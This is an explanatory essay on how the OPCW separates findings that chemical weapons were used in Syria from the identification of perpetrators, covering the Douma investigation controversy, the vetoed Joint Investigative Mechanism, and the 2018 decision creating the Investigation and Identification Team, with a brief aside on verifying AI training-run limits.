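# Separating the finding that a weapons violation occurred from the attribution of responsibility

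## The separate questions asked after an alleged violation

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body in The Hague, implements the treaty. When somebody alleges a breach, different parts of the OPCW answer different questions about it, sometimes years apart.

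For one attack in Syria, the OPCW made the two findings four years apart. In January 2022 its Fact-Finding Mission (FFM), which determines whether toxic chemicals were used as weapons in Syria, reported on an incident near Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. The FFM found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a chlorine cylinder as a weapon and that the cylinder had ruptured and released a toxic irritant, but it did not say who had used it (OPCW, 2022). In 2026 the Investigation and Identification Team (IIT), which member states created in 2018 to identify perpetrators, concluded that a Syrian Arab Air Force helicopter had dropped the cylinder (OPCW, 2026). As AFP's *Assad forces injured 35 in 2016 chlorine attack* (2026) pointed out, the attack was already well documented, but the OPCW had never before accused the forces of former president Bashar al-Assad of carrying it out.

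### Five questions and who answers them

The OPCW divides this work among three organs. The Technical Secretariat is the permanent staff, led by a Director-General, and includes both Syria teams. The Executive Council consists of 41 member states elected by the full membership. The Conference of the States Parties includes every member state, oversees the treaty's implementation and reviews compliance with it. The United Nations and the courts are outside the OPCW but are involved in the later questions.

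| Question | Name of the answer | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Did a banned act occur? | Finding of occurrence | Technical Secretariat (for Syria, the FFM) |
| Who carried it out? | Identification of perpetrators | Technical Secretariat (for Syria, the IIT) |
| Is a state legally responsible? | State responsibility | Neither Syria team; the Council and Conference meet the question when they judge compliance |
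| Has a member broken the treaty? | Finding of noncompliance | Executive Council and Conference |
| What follows? | Measures against the state, or prosecution of individuals | Conference and UN Security Council; courts |

An inquiry can stop after any of these answers. The FFM's mandate, as the OPCW describes it, does not include identifying who is responsible, and the IIT can investigate only incidents in which the FFM has found use or likely use. A positive finding does not always lead to identifying who was responsible. After the poisonings of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in 2018 and the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020, the Secretariat confirmed that the poison was a Novichok-type nerve agent but did not formally designate Russia as a violator, as Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny* recounts.

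Perpetrators can also be identified more or less completely. The IIT looks for individuals, entities, groups and governments "directly or indirectly involved" in an attack, not only whoever physically released the chemical. At Kafr Zeita, the team identified the type of helicopter, the airbase it flew from and the formation that controlled it, the Tiger Forces. It could not establish the chain of command behind the specific order with the certainty it requires, so it firmly identified the air force as responsible but only partly identified the people in charge.

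After technical staff identify a perpetrator, governments decide whether to make a finding of noncompliance. In July 2020, the IIT's first report, on three attacks at the Syrian town of Ltamenah in March 2017, came before the Executive Council. The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* called the finding the first time the Secretariat had formally charged a member with breaching the ban on use. In the report itself, however, the OPCW (2020) stated that the team's mandate is to establish facts and that it has no authority to make final findings of noncompliance. Both descriptions are fair. Other governments can hardly treat compliance as an open question once technical staff have concluded that a country's air force dropped sarin, but they still decide whether to declare a breach and what to do about it.

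The Convention provides a graduated set of responses. Under Article XII, in the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the Executive Council may first ask a state to correct a situation that raises compliance problems. If the state fails to do so in the time allowed, the Conference may, on the Council's recommendation, restrict or suspend its rights and privileges under the treaty. The Conference may also recommend collective measures to the members if prohibited activities could seriously damage the treaty's object and purpose. It must bring particularly grave cases to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. Of these bodies, only the Security Council can impose binding measures, and Russia holds a veto there, as Meduza observes. Very little action may therefore follow even if every earlier question is answered accurately.

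### Findings of fact and findings of law

In its fifth report, on Kafr Zeita, the IIT distinguishes factual findings from legal ones. Factual findings bear on "the imputation of a specific human conduct to an individual or an entity". Legal findings concern whether that conduct was wrongful under the applicable law and what liability results. The team makes only factual findings. Its coordinator drew the same distinction in 2020, in remarks on the team's first report (OPCW, 2020).

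The decision that created the IIT uses the word "perpetrator", which in ordinary use suggests guilt. The IIT found the same suggestion of crime or wrongdoing in the Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish texts, while the Arabic text refers simply to those who engaged in the use of chemical weapons. The team interpreted the word as not implying criminal liability, because the IIT is not a judicial body and cannot compel anyone to hand over information or issue binding verdicts. Courts decide whether a person is guilty, and the IIT helps them indirectly by preserving its material for a UN mechanism that prepares case files on crimes committed in Syria.

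The boundary is less clear when the perpetrator is a government. Saying that an air force helicopter dropped a cylinder is a statement of fact, but saying that Syria did it is usually considered partly a statement of law, because legal rules determine whose acts count as a country's own. Some jurists disagree. The IIT supports its distinction by citing a work by the Italian international lawyer Gaetano Arangio-Ruiz whose subtitle refers to the "factual nature" of attributing conduct to a state. The disagreement has little practical effect when the perpetrator wears a uniform, but much more when the perpetrator is a militia, a contractor or a company.

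### Three meanings of "attribution"

Part of the difficulty lies in the word "attribution", which specialists apply to three separate inquiries.

For a chemist, attribution usually means tracing a material's origin, which is the stock, factory or production method behind a sample. The 2018 decision relies heavily on this sense. It instructs the Secretariat to identify perpetrators by reporting all information potentially relevant to the "origin" of the weapons, a word also used in the Convention's rules on investigating alleged use. Using this approach at Ltamenah, the IIT identified a key chemical component that linked the sarin dropped on the town to sarin that the Syrian government had produced, according to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks*.

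Investigators use "attribution" to mean identifying whoever carried out the act. The chemical's origin is evidence of who that was, but cannot settle the question alone. A rebel group might steal a government's sarin, and an industrial chlorine cylinder may have passed through many hands before anyone turned it into a weapon. Investigators may also identify the user without ever learning where the chemical came from.

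International lawyers ask whether the conduct counts as an act of a state. The standard rules are in the articles on the responsibility of states for wrongful acts by the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of jurists. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it under international law and breaches one of its international obligations. Neither condition implies the other, so even an appalling act may not be attributable to the government.

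Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is an act of that state, whatever the organ's function or rank, and whether it belongs to the central government or a regional one. An air force is plainly such an organ. Article 7 adds that the conduct remains the state's even when the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions, provided it was acting in its official capacity. In a case like Kafr Zeita, a prosecutor trying to convict a particular general would need evidence of who gave the order. Syria's responsibility as a state depends far less on that missing evidence, because the acts of its air force are its own whether or not the order came from the top.

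The conduct of private persons is generally not an act of the state, even if they are its nationals or residents. The main exception, in Article 8, covers people who are in fact acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control, in carrying out the conduct. International courts have disagreed about how much control this requires. In Nicaragua's case over American support for the contra rebels, the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own planning, direction and support, but refused to treat everything the contras did as American conduct. The Court required effective control of the particular operations, which money, equipment and general dependence did not establish. In the *Tadić* case, the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal later accepted a looser test of "overall control", under which a state must have a part in planning and supervising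 military operations, beyond financing and equipping the force. The International Law Commission played down the conflict, noting that the tribunal was dealing with individual criminal responsibility and the law of armed conflict, and the Court with state responsibility.

A government can also be responsible for what it fails to do. If private persons storm an embassy, the host country has not itself seized it, but it breaches its own duty if it takes no proper steps to protect or recover the building. The OPCW's Kafr Zeita report describes a similar rule under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A member is directly responsible if it uses chemical weapons, and indirectly responsible if, for instance, it fails to investigate or punish their use by others on its territory. Indirect responsibility requires no proof that the government was involved in the attack.

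### How sure the investigators must be

The phrase "reasonable grounds to believe" appears in both Kafr Zeita conclusions, the FFM's on use and the IIT's on the user. The IIT explains this standard as a sufficient and reliable body of information, and international fact-finding missions and commissions of inquiry commonly apply it. It is lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt typically required for a criminal conviction, but well above suspicion. In the Ltamenah case, the IIT reported that its conclusions were the only ones it could reasonably draw from the information as a whole.

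Investigators apply the standard to each proposition separately, which is how the IIT could be satisfied about the helicopter but not about the order. A court would have to weigh the evidence afresh rather than adopt such a finding as a verdict. The IIT anticipates this by keeping its records in a form that later investigators can use and by following chain-of-custody rules, which document who held each piece of evidence from the moment it was collected or received.

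### Why a finding of occurrence can already involve purpose

The opening question requires a judgment about human intentions as well as chemistry because of how the Convention defines a chemical weapon. Toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them count as chemical weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities fit that purpose. The OPCW calls this the general purpose criterion. According to OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, a chemical may qualify "depending on its intended purpose".

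A test based on intent alone would be easy to abuse, since a government could declare a peaceful purpose for almost anything. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's national authority for the Convention, points out that the condition on types and quantities guards against this by adding an objective test. Munitions and other equipment count as chemical weapons if they were specifically designed for chemical attacks.

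Investigators have to consider purpose when deciding whether chlorine was used as a weapon, because it is an ordinary industrial chemical. The markings on the Kafr Zeita cylinder indicated that its manufacturer had made it in 2001 to store pressurised chlorine. Such a cylinder is not in itself a weapon. A laboratory can report that chlorine escaped from it, but an accidental leak would also leave chlorine behind. When the FFM concludes that a cylinder was "used as a weapon", it has therefore already judged that the release was neither accidental nor part of a peaceful use.

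That judgment can be made without naming anyone, since circumstances may make it clear that somebody meant to cause harm but not who. A footnote in the first report of the OPCW's IIT addresses the allegation, common in the Syrian war, that rebels staged attacks to blame the government. The team reasoned that if the stagers released a real chemical weapon, the staging would itself be "use" under the Convention, so the finding that use occurred would stand and only the identity of the perpetrator would change.

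### The same questions for AI

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, and for the largest models it occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. If states agreed to limit such runs, a verifier might detect a forbidden one without learning whose it was, because the chips could be in one country, belong to a company from a second and be used by a customer in a third. Whether the customer was acting for a government, and whether the country hosting the chips had neglected its own duties, would be further questions. If the limit depended on what a model was for, the verifier would have to establish that purpose before finding that a violation had occurred.

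## How the Fact-Finding Mission establishes use without naming a user

The OPCW's Director-General announced the FFM on 29 April 2014, after repeated allegations of chemical attacks in Syria. The OPCW says the mission's legal basis is the Director-General's general authority to uphold the Convention's object and purpose, backed by decisions of the Executive Council and the Security Council and by Syria's acceptance. The Syrian government, which its opponents were accusing of the attacks, had therefore consented to the FFM's work from the beginning.

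By a 2024 count, the FFM had issued 21 reports on 74 alleged attacks. It concluded that chemical weapons were used or likely used in 20 cases: chlorine in 14, sarin in three and mustard agent in three. In the other 54 it made no such finding, which may only mean that the evidence was too thin to settle the matter. The FFM sometimes words a negative result more firmly. After the Syrian government reported an attack at Al-Yarmouk in October 2017, the FFM found "no reasonable grounds" to conclude that chemicals were used as a weapon there.

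### From an allegation to a set of samples

In April 2018 Syrian government forces were close to retaking Douma, an opposition-held town on the outskirts of Damascus. Reports and videos of a chemical attack there began to circulate on 7 April. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Fact-Finding Mission* (2019), the Secretariat's Information Cell searched news media, blogs and NGO websites, and rated the allegation as highly credible. The Director-General opened an on-site investigation on that basis. The mission later used online videos and photographs for planning and comparison, but did not base its conclusion on them.

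Syria had already denied the attack and accused the media wing of Jaysh al-Islam, a rebel group, of fabricating it when its delegation asked the OPCW on 10 April to send the FFM urgently. Russia, Syria's ally, welcomed the request and promised to help. The team arrived in Syria on 14 April but did not reach its first site in Douma until 21 April, two weeks after the alleged attack. Syrian and Russian officials warned of mines and sleeper cells, the UN's security staff agreed, and attackers fired on a reconnaissance party at one of the sites.

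The inspectors interviewed 39 people, 13 of them in Damascus. They let each witness recall events freely before asking follow-up questions, and recorded interviews with the witness's consent. The accounts conflicted. Some medical staff described patients choking on smoke and dust from the shelling, and said panic broke out when a stranger came into the emergency department shouting "Chemical!" They did not think the cases looked like the results of a chemical attack. Other staff, and people who had sheltered in nearby basements, described a smell of chlorine, a yellow-green cloud, and bodies with foam at the mouth. The FFM set out both versions without explaining how it had weighed them.

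The procedure for physical samples was much stricter. Inspectors used their own equipment, sealed each sample, and filmed and photographed the process in front of Syrian representatives. Staff at the OPCW Laboratory then opened and split the samples, again with a Syrian representative present. They gave portions to Syria and to designated laboratories, which work independently of one another within a worldwide OPCW network. Comparing the portions could have revealed a laboratory's mistake or tampering in The Hague. Witnesses also handed over samples, but the FFM could document custody of those only after receiving them.

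The FFM brought back 129 samples and had laboratories analyse 44 of them, in batches of 31 and 13. It chose the samples most likely to be informative or to degrade.

### What the chemistry could show

The FFM looked for stable compounds that chlorine leaves behind in wood, concrete and cloth, because it did not expect to find the gas itself two weeks after a release. Chlorine gas reacts quickly with moisture to form hydrochloric and hypochlorous acids, and sunlight breaks it down.

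One of these was bornyl chloride, which does not occur naturally. It forms when hydrogen chloride, a breakdown product of chlorine, reacts with a substance common in coniferous wood. Two laboratories found it in a damp slat of wood from beneath one of the two gas cylinders at the centre of the case. One of the laboratories also found it in wood from the basement of the building where witnesses had filmed most of the dead. This was inconclusive on its own because phosgene and cyanogen chloride, two other poisonous gases, also break down into hydrogen chloride.

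The laboratories found trichlorophenol in all the wood samples that the FFM discussed. Hypochlorous acid can produce it but hydrochloric acid cannot, so phosgene or cyanogen chloride could not have been the only chemical present. Household bleach can also produce trichlorophenol, but the inspectors saw no signs of bleach at either site. In the flat that contained one of the cylinders, they saw that the metal fittings had corroded, from the chandelier to the drawer handles. The FFM concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that chlorine gas had been present. The laboratories found no trace of a nerve agent, although some early reports had mentioned sarin.

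The medical evidence was weaker. Witnesses reported 43 deaths, but residents had buried the bodies before the inspectors could enter Douma. Syria set conditions for exhuming them, and the Secretariat eventually dropped the idea because of the time that had passed. The victims' symptoms and rapid collapse indicated that they had inhaled an irritant or toxic substance, but the FFM could not identify it without autopsies or samples from the bodies.

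The conclusions reflect these differences in strength: the FFM was surer that there had been an attack than of where the gas had come from. Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* (2019) reports that the FFM found "reasonable grounds" for believing that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, called the chemical "likely" to have been chlorine gas, and considered it "possible" that the gas had come from the two cylinders.

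### The details that pointed to an aircraft

Both objects were yellow industrial gas cylinders about 1.4 metres long. One rested on a roof terrace of the apartment block where most of the dead lay (the FFM's Location 2), with its nozzle over a hole in the reinforced concrete. The other lay on a bed in a top-floor flat in another residential building (Location 4). The roof above had a hole of about 166 by 105 centimetres.

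The FFM commissioned separate analyses from three outside experts in three countries, with backgrounds that included engineering, ballistics and metallurgy. Their computer models indicated that the damage at Location 2 was consistent with the cylinder making the hole. The experts suggested that it did not fall through because it had first hit the roof and walls above the terrace and lost speed. In the models of Location 4, a cylinder came through the roof roughly parallel to the ground, hit the floor at a lower speed and continued on a changed path to where the inspectors found it.

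The inspectors also considered whether an explosion had made the hole at Location 2, and noticed a similar crater on a nearby roof. They judged an explosion unlikely because they found none of the fragmentation marks a blast would have left.

The FFM's report did not mention who might have dropped anything. Readers could infer this from the evidence, as the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Confirms Chlorine Use. It's Time to Assign Blame* did within weeks. It listed the metal frame and tail fins that had originally accompanied the cylinder at Location 2, the broken concrete, the dent in the cylinder's nose and the lattice marks from an impact. All of these suggested a fall from an aircraft, and in Syria the government had aircraft while armed groups did not. Witnesses had also told the FFM they heard a sound like falling barrels. But Russia was flying missions in Syria too, and a dented cylinder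 does not show which air force, base or unit dropped it.

Some of this evidence had changed before the inspectors arrived. At Location 2 somebody had moved the cylinder several times and taken samples from it, and the frame and fins visible in early videos had disappeared. The FFM asked Syria on 26 April to move both cylinders to a safe place where it could seal them. Syria refused at first, saying it needed them for a criminal investigation, and the FFM did not apply its seals until early June.

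### "Dropped or placed by hand"

In May 2019, about ten weeks after the final report, a group of academics called the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media published an engineering assessment that had leaked from the OPCW. Ian Henderson, a veteran OPCW inspector who had been in Damascus during the investigation, wrote the assessment and concluded that both cylinders were more probably placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft.

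His conclusion was relevant to whether there had been an attack at all. With chlorine, a finding of use depends on how the gas got there. If the cylinders fell from the sky, they were almost certainly munitions. If somebody carried them upstairs, the scene might have been fabricated without any attack, or somebody might have staged a real release of gas, which would still count as use.

The same conclusion about how the cylinders arrived also largely settled whether the government side or the rebels were responsible. On the evening of 7 April, only the government side had aircraft that could have dropped a cylinder on Douma, and the rebels, who held the town, were best placed to carry one up a staircase.

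OPCW Director-General Fernando Arias told member states in May 2019 that Henderson's assessment pointed to possible attribution, which was outside the FFM's mandate, and that Henderson should submit it to the new IIT. There is some logic in this, since Henderson had explicitly compared delivery by aircraft with placement by hand, while the FFM had asked only whether the damage matched an impact. But the two possible findings were treated unequally. The FFM could publish as a technical result that a cylinder had smashed through a roof, even though this had implications for who was responsible, while the opposite finding counted as attribution and the published report did not discuss it.

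### The inspectors' objections and the OPCW's reply

Henderson presented his case publicly on 20 January 2020, by video link, at an informal meeting of Security Council members that Russia had convened. In *Statement by Ian Henderson*, Henderson (2020) rejected the label of whistleblower. According to a summary in a United Nations (2020) document, he still held the OPCW in the highest regard and wanted the matter resolved "through the rigors of science and engineering". He said that by July 2018 the team had "serious misgivings that a chemical attack had occurred". Consortium News, an outlet sympathetic to him, quotes him as complaining that managers had then handed the work to a new "core team" and in effect dismissed the inspectors who had been to Douma. He called the final findings "a complete turnaround".

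Brendan Whelan, a chemist on the FFM, objected mainly to how his superiors had edited the team's drafts. WikiLeaks published one of his emails in November 2019, and a news report on the aggregator CIMPLE summarised it as accusing the OPCW of altering the investigators' original findings to make the evidence of a chemical attack seem more conclusive. Whelan complained that an edited draft from June 2018 described chlorine as likely to have come from the cylinders, and that it called the levels of chlorinated compounds high when most were only traces. Al-Bab points out that four of the six documents leaked by mid-December 2019 concerned the interim report of July 2018, not the final one. The final report contains neither of the phrases he disputed, but it gives no concentrations for the chlorinated organic compounds, so an outside chemist cannot check how much weight the compounds deserve as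 evidence.

The OPCW investigated the leak. Its *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) refers to Henderson and Whelan as Inspectors A and B. External investigators interviewed 29 people, but both men refused to cooperate. The investigators found that Henderson had never been a member of the FFM and had played only a minor supporting role, including taking measurements at one site and helping to process the cylinders. They also found that after the team leader told him to stop contacting outsiders, he enlisted university professors, misled them into thinking the OPCW had officially engaged them, and gave them a USB drive containing highly protected files.

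Whelan had never left the command post in Damascus because he had not completed the training for field deployment. He had raised concerns about the draft interim report but then agreed in writing to the version the OPCW released. He left the organisation in August 2018 and kept discussing confidential details of the case with its staff. The investigators found that both men had committed serious breaches of confidentiality, but they did not have enough evidence that either had passed the assessment to the website.

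An inspector who breaks confidentiality rules can still be right about how the cylinders arrived. On that question, the OPCW said that both men had incomplete information, because the FFM did most of its analysis in the seven months before the final report, after they had stopped working on it.

The FFM's timeline supports that answer better for Henderson than for Whelan. The outside engineering studies arrived in December 2018, and Henderson had no access to them. But by the end of May 2018, the FFM had already conducted 34 of its 39 interviews and received the laboratory results for the larger batch of samples. Whelan's doubts were about the chemistry, and the FFM had most of that evidence before he left.

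Outside critics went further than either inspector. The *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission* argues that the FFM attributed everything it saw to a chemical attack without considering any other explanation, and that it merged the testimony into a single account without analysing the discrepancies. The criticism of how the FFM handled testimony is fair. The broader charge is overstated, because the FFM did consider other gases, bleach and an explosion. But the charge is accurate about the explanation that mattered most to the dispute, since the FFM's report never considers whether somebody had carried the cylinders into place.

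### What the IIT concluded in 2023

The IIT took up that possibility when it investigated Douma from January 2021 to December 2022. It began with the FFM's findings, then obtained the analytical data behind the FFM's report, asked designated laboratories to search that data for specific chemicals, and commissioned new analyses. According to the OPCW (2023), the IIT reviewed more than 19,000 files, 66 witness statements and data on 70 samples. Its experts modelled how the gas had spread and ran trials in which they dropped cylinders. The published report includes about thirty pages on the impact and delivery of the cylinders, with a separate assessment of ways they could have arrived other than by air.

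The IIT found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Mi-8/17 helicopter of the Syrian Arab Air Force had dropped both cylinders between 19:10 and 19:40. The helicopter had taken off from Dumayr airbase and was under the control of the Tiger Forces, the same elite formation as at Kafr Zeita. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack* reports that the team also identified four alleged perpetrators in one air force unit but did not publish their names. The team tested theories that Russia had backed, including that rebels had planted the cylinders and the bodies and that the gas had come from a nearby warehouse, but could not substantiate them.

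The new findings went well beyond adding a culprit to the old ones.

| Question | FFM, 2019 | IIT, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Which chemical was it? | Likely chlorine gas | Chlorine gas |
| Where did it come from? | Possibly the two cylinders | The two cylinders, one of which ruptured only partially |
| How did the cylinders arrive? | Damage consistent with an impact | At least one helicopter dropped them |
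| What killed the victims? | An inhaled irritant or toxic substance that the FFM could not identify | Chlorine from the cylinder at Location 2, which killed 43 named people |
| Who was responsible? | Outside the mandate | The Syrian Arab Air Force, under the control of the Tiger Forces |

In four of the five rows, the IIT strengthened the finding about what had happened, because asking who was responsible required it to examine the physical events more closely. On the evidence now public, the case that the cylinders fell from a helicopter is much stronger than Henderson's alternative. It rests on more data and on physical trials, and the IIT examined the rival explanation openly. Syria never let the IIT visit the sites, which put it at a disadvantage compared with the FFM. It depended on the FFM's samples and measurements, along with material from other sources.

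### Whether silence about blame protected the finding

The hard case of Douma weakens one argument for separating findings of use from attribution, which is that nobody has a reason to discredit a technical body that names nobody.

The FFM's report, published on 1 March 2019, accused no one. Russia rejected it and said that the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation, had "staged" the attack, as The National's *Chlorine used in attack on Syria's Douma* reported. Syria sent the Secretariat technical objections on 11 March, and Russia sent its own on 26 April. The OPCW (2019) published the Secretariat's replies to both that May. In January 2020 Russia held an Arria-formula meeting, apparently its first since 1998, according to Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meeting on Syria Chemical Weapons* (2020). By then some critics were attacking the FFM's whole record. *How the OPCW's investigation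 of the Douma incident was nobbled* calls for an independent re-examination of all the FFM's earlier investigations of alleged attacks in Syria.

The FFM's silence about who was responsible gave it little protection, partly because others had already assigned blame. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government targets a week after the Douma attack, before the inspectors had entered the town. Any FFM finding about chlorine would therefore support or undermine the case for those strikes, and the Syrian government's defenders claimed that the OPCW had manipulated its evidence to justify them. Anyone who accepted that the cylinders had fallen from the air could also work out who had probably dropped them.

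Leaving the question of delivery by aircraft to somebody else also had a drawback. Because the FFM saw that question as outside its role, it published its engineering conclusions with only a one-page summary of the outside experts' methods and did not answer the obvious rival theory. A leaked document offered an explanation where the FFM had not, and the IIT published its detailed answer almost four years after the FFM's report.

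The FFM's limited mandate may have helped it gain access. Syria invited the FFM, gave its inspectors escorts and let them take samples, though it did not open some of the apartments they asked to enter at Location 2. The IIT got no access, and Syria and Russia denied that the team was legal. The comparison is imperfect, because Syria may have welcomed the FFM in the hope that it would find nothing, and Russia had objected to earlier inquiries that assigned blame. Still, samples the inspectors collected under a mandate that did not allow them to name a user became part of the evidence against the Syrian air force.

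## How states gave the OPCW the power to identify perpetrators

When the FFM began confirming chemical attacks in Syria, no international body was responsible for identifying the perpetrators. The UN Security Council, including Russia, voted unanimously to create one on 7 August 2015. Resolution 2235 provided for a Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM), which the UN and the OPCW would run together for one year. The JIM was to identify "to the greatest extent feasible" the individuals, entities, groups or governments that had carried out, organised or sponsored chemical attacks, or had otherwise been involved in them (UN, 2015).

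The JIM built on the FFM's findings, which began the two-stage arrangement, with each stage in a separate organisation. A three-member Leadership Panel decided whom to name. According to The Trench, the panel graded its evidence as overwhelming, substantial or sufficient. "Sufficient", the lowest grade, meant there was credible and reliable evidence for finding that a party was involved.

### Whom the JIM named

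The JIM first examined nine attacks from 2014 and 2015 and identified the user in four of them. It found that the Syrian armed forces had used chlorine at Talmenes in April 2014 and at Sarmin and Qmenas in March 2015. According to a UN summary of the JIM's conclusions, helicopters from a brigade based at the Hama and Humaymim airbases had carried out all three attacks. The JIM also found that Islamic State had used sulphur mustard at Marea in August 2015.

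In October 2017 the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism also held Islamic State responsible for using sulphur mustard at Umm Hawsh in September 2016, and the Syrian government responsible for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. According to Hart's *Allegations of use of chemical weapons in Syria*, the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission had concluded that at least 86 people died at Khan Shaykhun.

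The JIM investigated eleven cases and identified a user in six. Arms Control Today reported four findings against the government in six investigations, counting only the cases in which the JIM identified a user.

### The vetoes of 2017

The Security Council had created the JIM unanimously but could not agree on how to respond to its findings. On 28 February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions on Syria based on those findings. In April Russia vetoed a resolution condemning the attack on Khan Shaykhun.

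The JIM also needed the Council's approval to continue. A renewal in 2016 had come late, and Uruguay's ambassador recalled that the JIM had been unable to operate for six months and had lost many experienced staff. The next renewal came to a vote on 24 October 2017, two days before the JIM was due to report on Khan Shaykhun. Eleven members voted in favour, but Russia vetoed it. According to the UN record, the Russian ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, argued that the Council should read the report before extending the JIM's mandate. He promised that Russia would accept "clear, incontrovertible evidence of guilt". Britain's ambassador replied that tying the mandate to the report was itself politicisation.

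Russia's point about the order of business had some support. Ethiopia voted for the renewal but said the Council could not overlook the concerns that Russia and Bolivia had raised. After the JIM published a report blaming Syria, however, Russia rejected the findings and demanded substantial reform of the process (Sanders-Zakre, *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*). On 16 November, Russia vetoed an American text, and a rival text that Russia had originally put forward won only four votes. The next day Japan proposed an extension of just 30 days. Twelve members supported it (UN 2017), but Russia vetoed that too, and the JIM's mandate then ran out.

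### The special session of June 2018

States that wanted the work to continue looked for a forum without a veto. In January 2018 France launched a partnership of governments against impunity for chemical attacks, and its members led the diplomatic campaign. Eleven states, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and the United States, asked for a special session of the OPCW's Conference of the States Parties. The Conference met in The Hague on 26 and 27 June 2018, less than four months after the Salisbury poisoning and less than three months after the attack on Douma.

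Britain submitted the main draft, with 30 co-sponsors. Kazakhstan, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi each proposed an amendment, and the Conference defeated all five. It then adopted the British text (C-SS-4/DEC.3) by 82 votes to 24. According to McLeish's *Chemical weapons*, another 26 states abstained.

The Arms Control Association, in *OPCW Investigation Confirms Syria Responsible for Three Chemical Attacks in 2017*, described this as more than two-thirds of the Conference. That is correct if one counts only the states that voted yes or no, 77 per cent of which were in favour. But the OPCW had 193 members, and well under half voted for the new power. The roll call in OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) lists India, South Africa, the Philippines, Botswana and Namibia among the 24 opponents, so not all of them were allies of Syria or Russia.

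### What the mandate covers

The central provision is paragraph 10 of the OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), in which the Conference instructed the Secretariat to "put in place arrangements to identify the perpetrators" of chemical attacks in Syria. The Conference left the form of those arrangements open, and the Director-General set up the Investigation and Identification Team (IIT), which began work in June 2019.

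The standing mandate applies only to Syria. For attacks elsewhere, paragraph 20 allows the Director-General to provide experts to help identify those responsible, but only if a member state is investigating a possible attack on its own territory and asks for help. A government that carries out an attack on its own territory can therefore keep these experts from being sent under paragraph 20 by not requesting them.

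Within Syria, the IIT may take up an incident only if the FFM "determines or has determined" that use or likely use occurred. The wording covers future findings as well as past ones, so the IIT could investigate Kafr Zeita after the FFM reported on it in 2022. The IIT cannot open a case based only on evidence from a UN human rights inquiry or a non-governmental organisation. It also cannot investigate the sarin attack on Ghouta in August 2013, which killed an estimated 1,400 people, because that happened before the FFM existed and before Syria joined the Convention. This condition gives the FFM's findings a consequence they did not have in 2014, because if the FFM finds too little evidence of use, nobody at the OPCW may investigate who was responsible.

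The mandate also excludes some of the JIM's cases, though the exact limit is debatable. The Conference restricted the IIT to cases on which the JIM "has not issued a report". The Trench takes this to mean that the IIT cannot revisit anything the JIM assessed. The IIT describes a broader remit, covering incidents on which the JIM had not reached a final conclusion. The two readings differ on the five attacks that the JIM examined without naming a perpetrator. One of these, at Kafr Zeita on 18 April 2014, appears in the UN text of the JIM's third report. The IIT nevertheless included it among the nine incidents it chose from 33 candidates in 2019, but has not published a report on it.

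The IIT's reports go to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General "for their consideration". Under paragraph 12, the Secretariat must also preserve its information and share it with the UN mechanism that the General Assembly set up in 2016 to prepare case files on crimes in Syria. The IIT does not make criminal findings or findings of noncompliance. The OPCW describes the IIT's role as helping the bodies that can make them, primarily the OPCW's own political organs, but also the courts, through the UN mechanism.

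### Whether the OPCW exceeded its powers

Russia announced its "categorical disagreement" after the vote. It argued that only the Security Council may take coercive measures against states, and that attribution is one of the most important parts of that power. Iran objected more narrowly that the Convention gives neither the Director-General nor the Secretariat a right or duty to attribute responsibility for chemical attacks. Syria listed eight reasons for voting no, including that the decision went beyond the Convention and that its sponsors had used threats and intimidation to pass it. At the treaty's review conference that November, opponents argued that states would have to amend the Convention before the OPCW could attribute responsibility.

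The majority answered in the decision's preamble, which relies on Article VIII of the Convention. Under paragraph 19, the Conference may take decisions on any question within the Convention's scope, and under paragraph 20 it must oversee implementation, promote the treaty's object and purpose, and review compliance. Under paragraph 37, the Secretariat carries out the Convention's verification measures, and under paragraph 40 it must inform the Executive Council of doubts about compliance that it cannot resolve with the member concerned.

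Russia's version of the objection is weak because it treats finding a fact as a form of coercion. The IIT cannot impose anything, and the Security Council keeps all its powers whatever the team concludes. Iran's version is more serious. No clause in Article VIII expressly tells the Secretariat to identify who used a chemical weapon, and paragraph 37 refers to measures "provided for in the Convention", which the IIT was not. The majority therefore has to rely on the Conference's general powers, but these are broad. Paragraph 40 also supports the majority, because the Secretariat can hardly report doubts about a member's compliance without naming the member. If the doubt is whether a state used chemical weapons, resolving it means finding out who used them.

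In practice, states settled the matter by voting. In November 2018 they rejected, by 82 votes to 30, a proposal from China and Russia for a working group to review how the OPCW was implementing the decision. Syria's objection ended with the change of government. OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026) reports that the new authorities recognised the Secretariat's mandates when the Director-General visited Damascus in February 2025.

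### The five reports

By January 2026 the IIT had published five reports on seven attacks.

| Incident | Date of attack | Agent | Party named | Date of report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ltamenah (three attacks) | 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | Sarin on 24 and 30 March, chlorine on 25 March | Syrian Arab Air Force | 8 April 2020 |
| Saraqib | 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian Arab Air Force | 12 April 2021 |
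| Douma | 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian Arab Air Force | 27 January 2023 |
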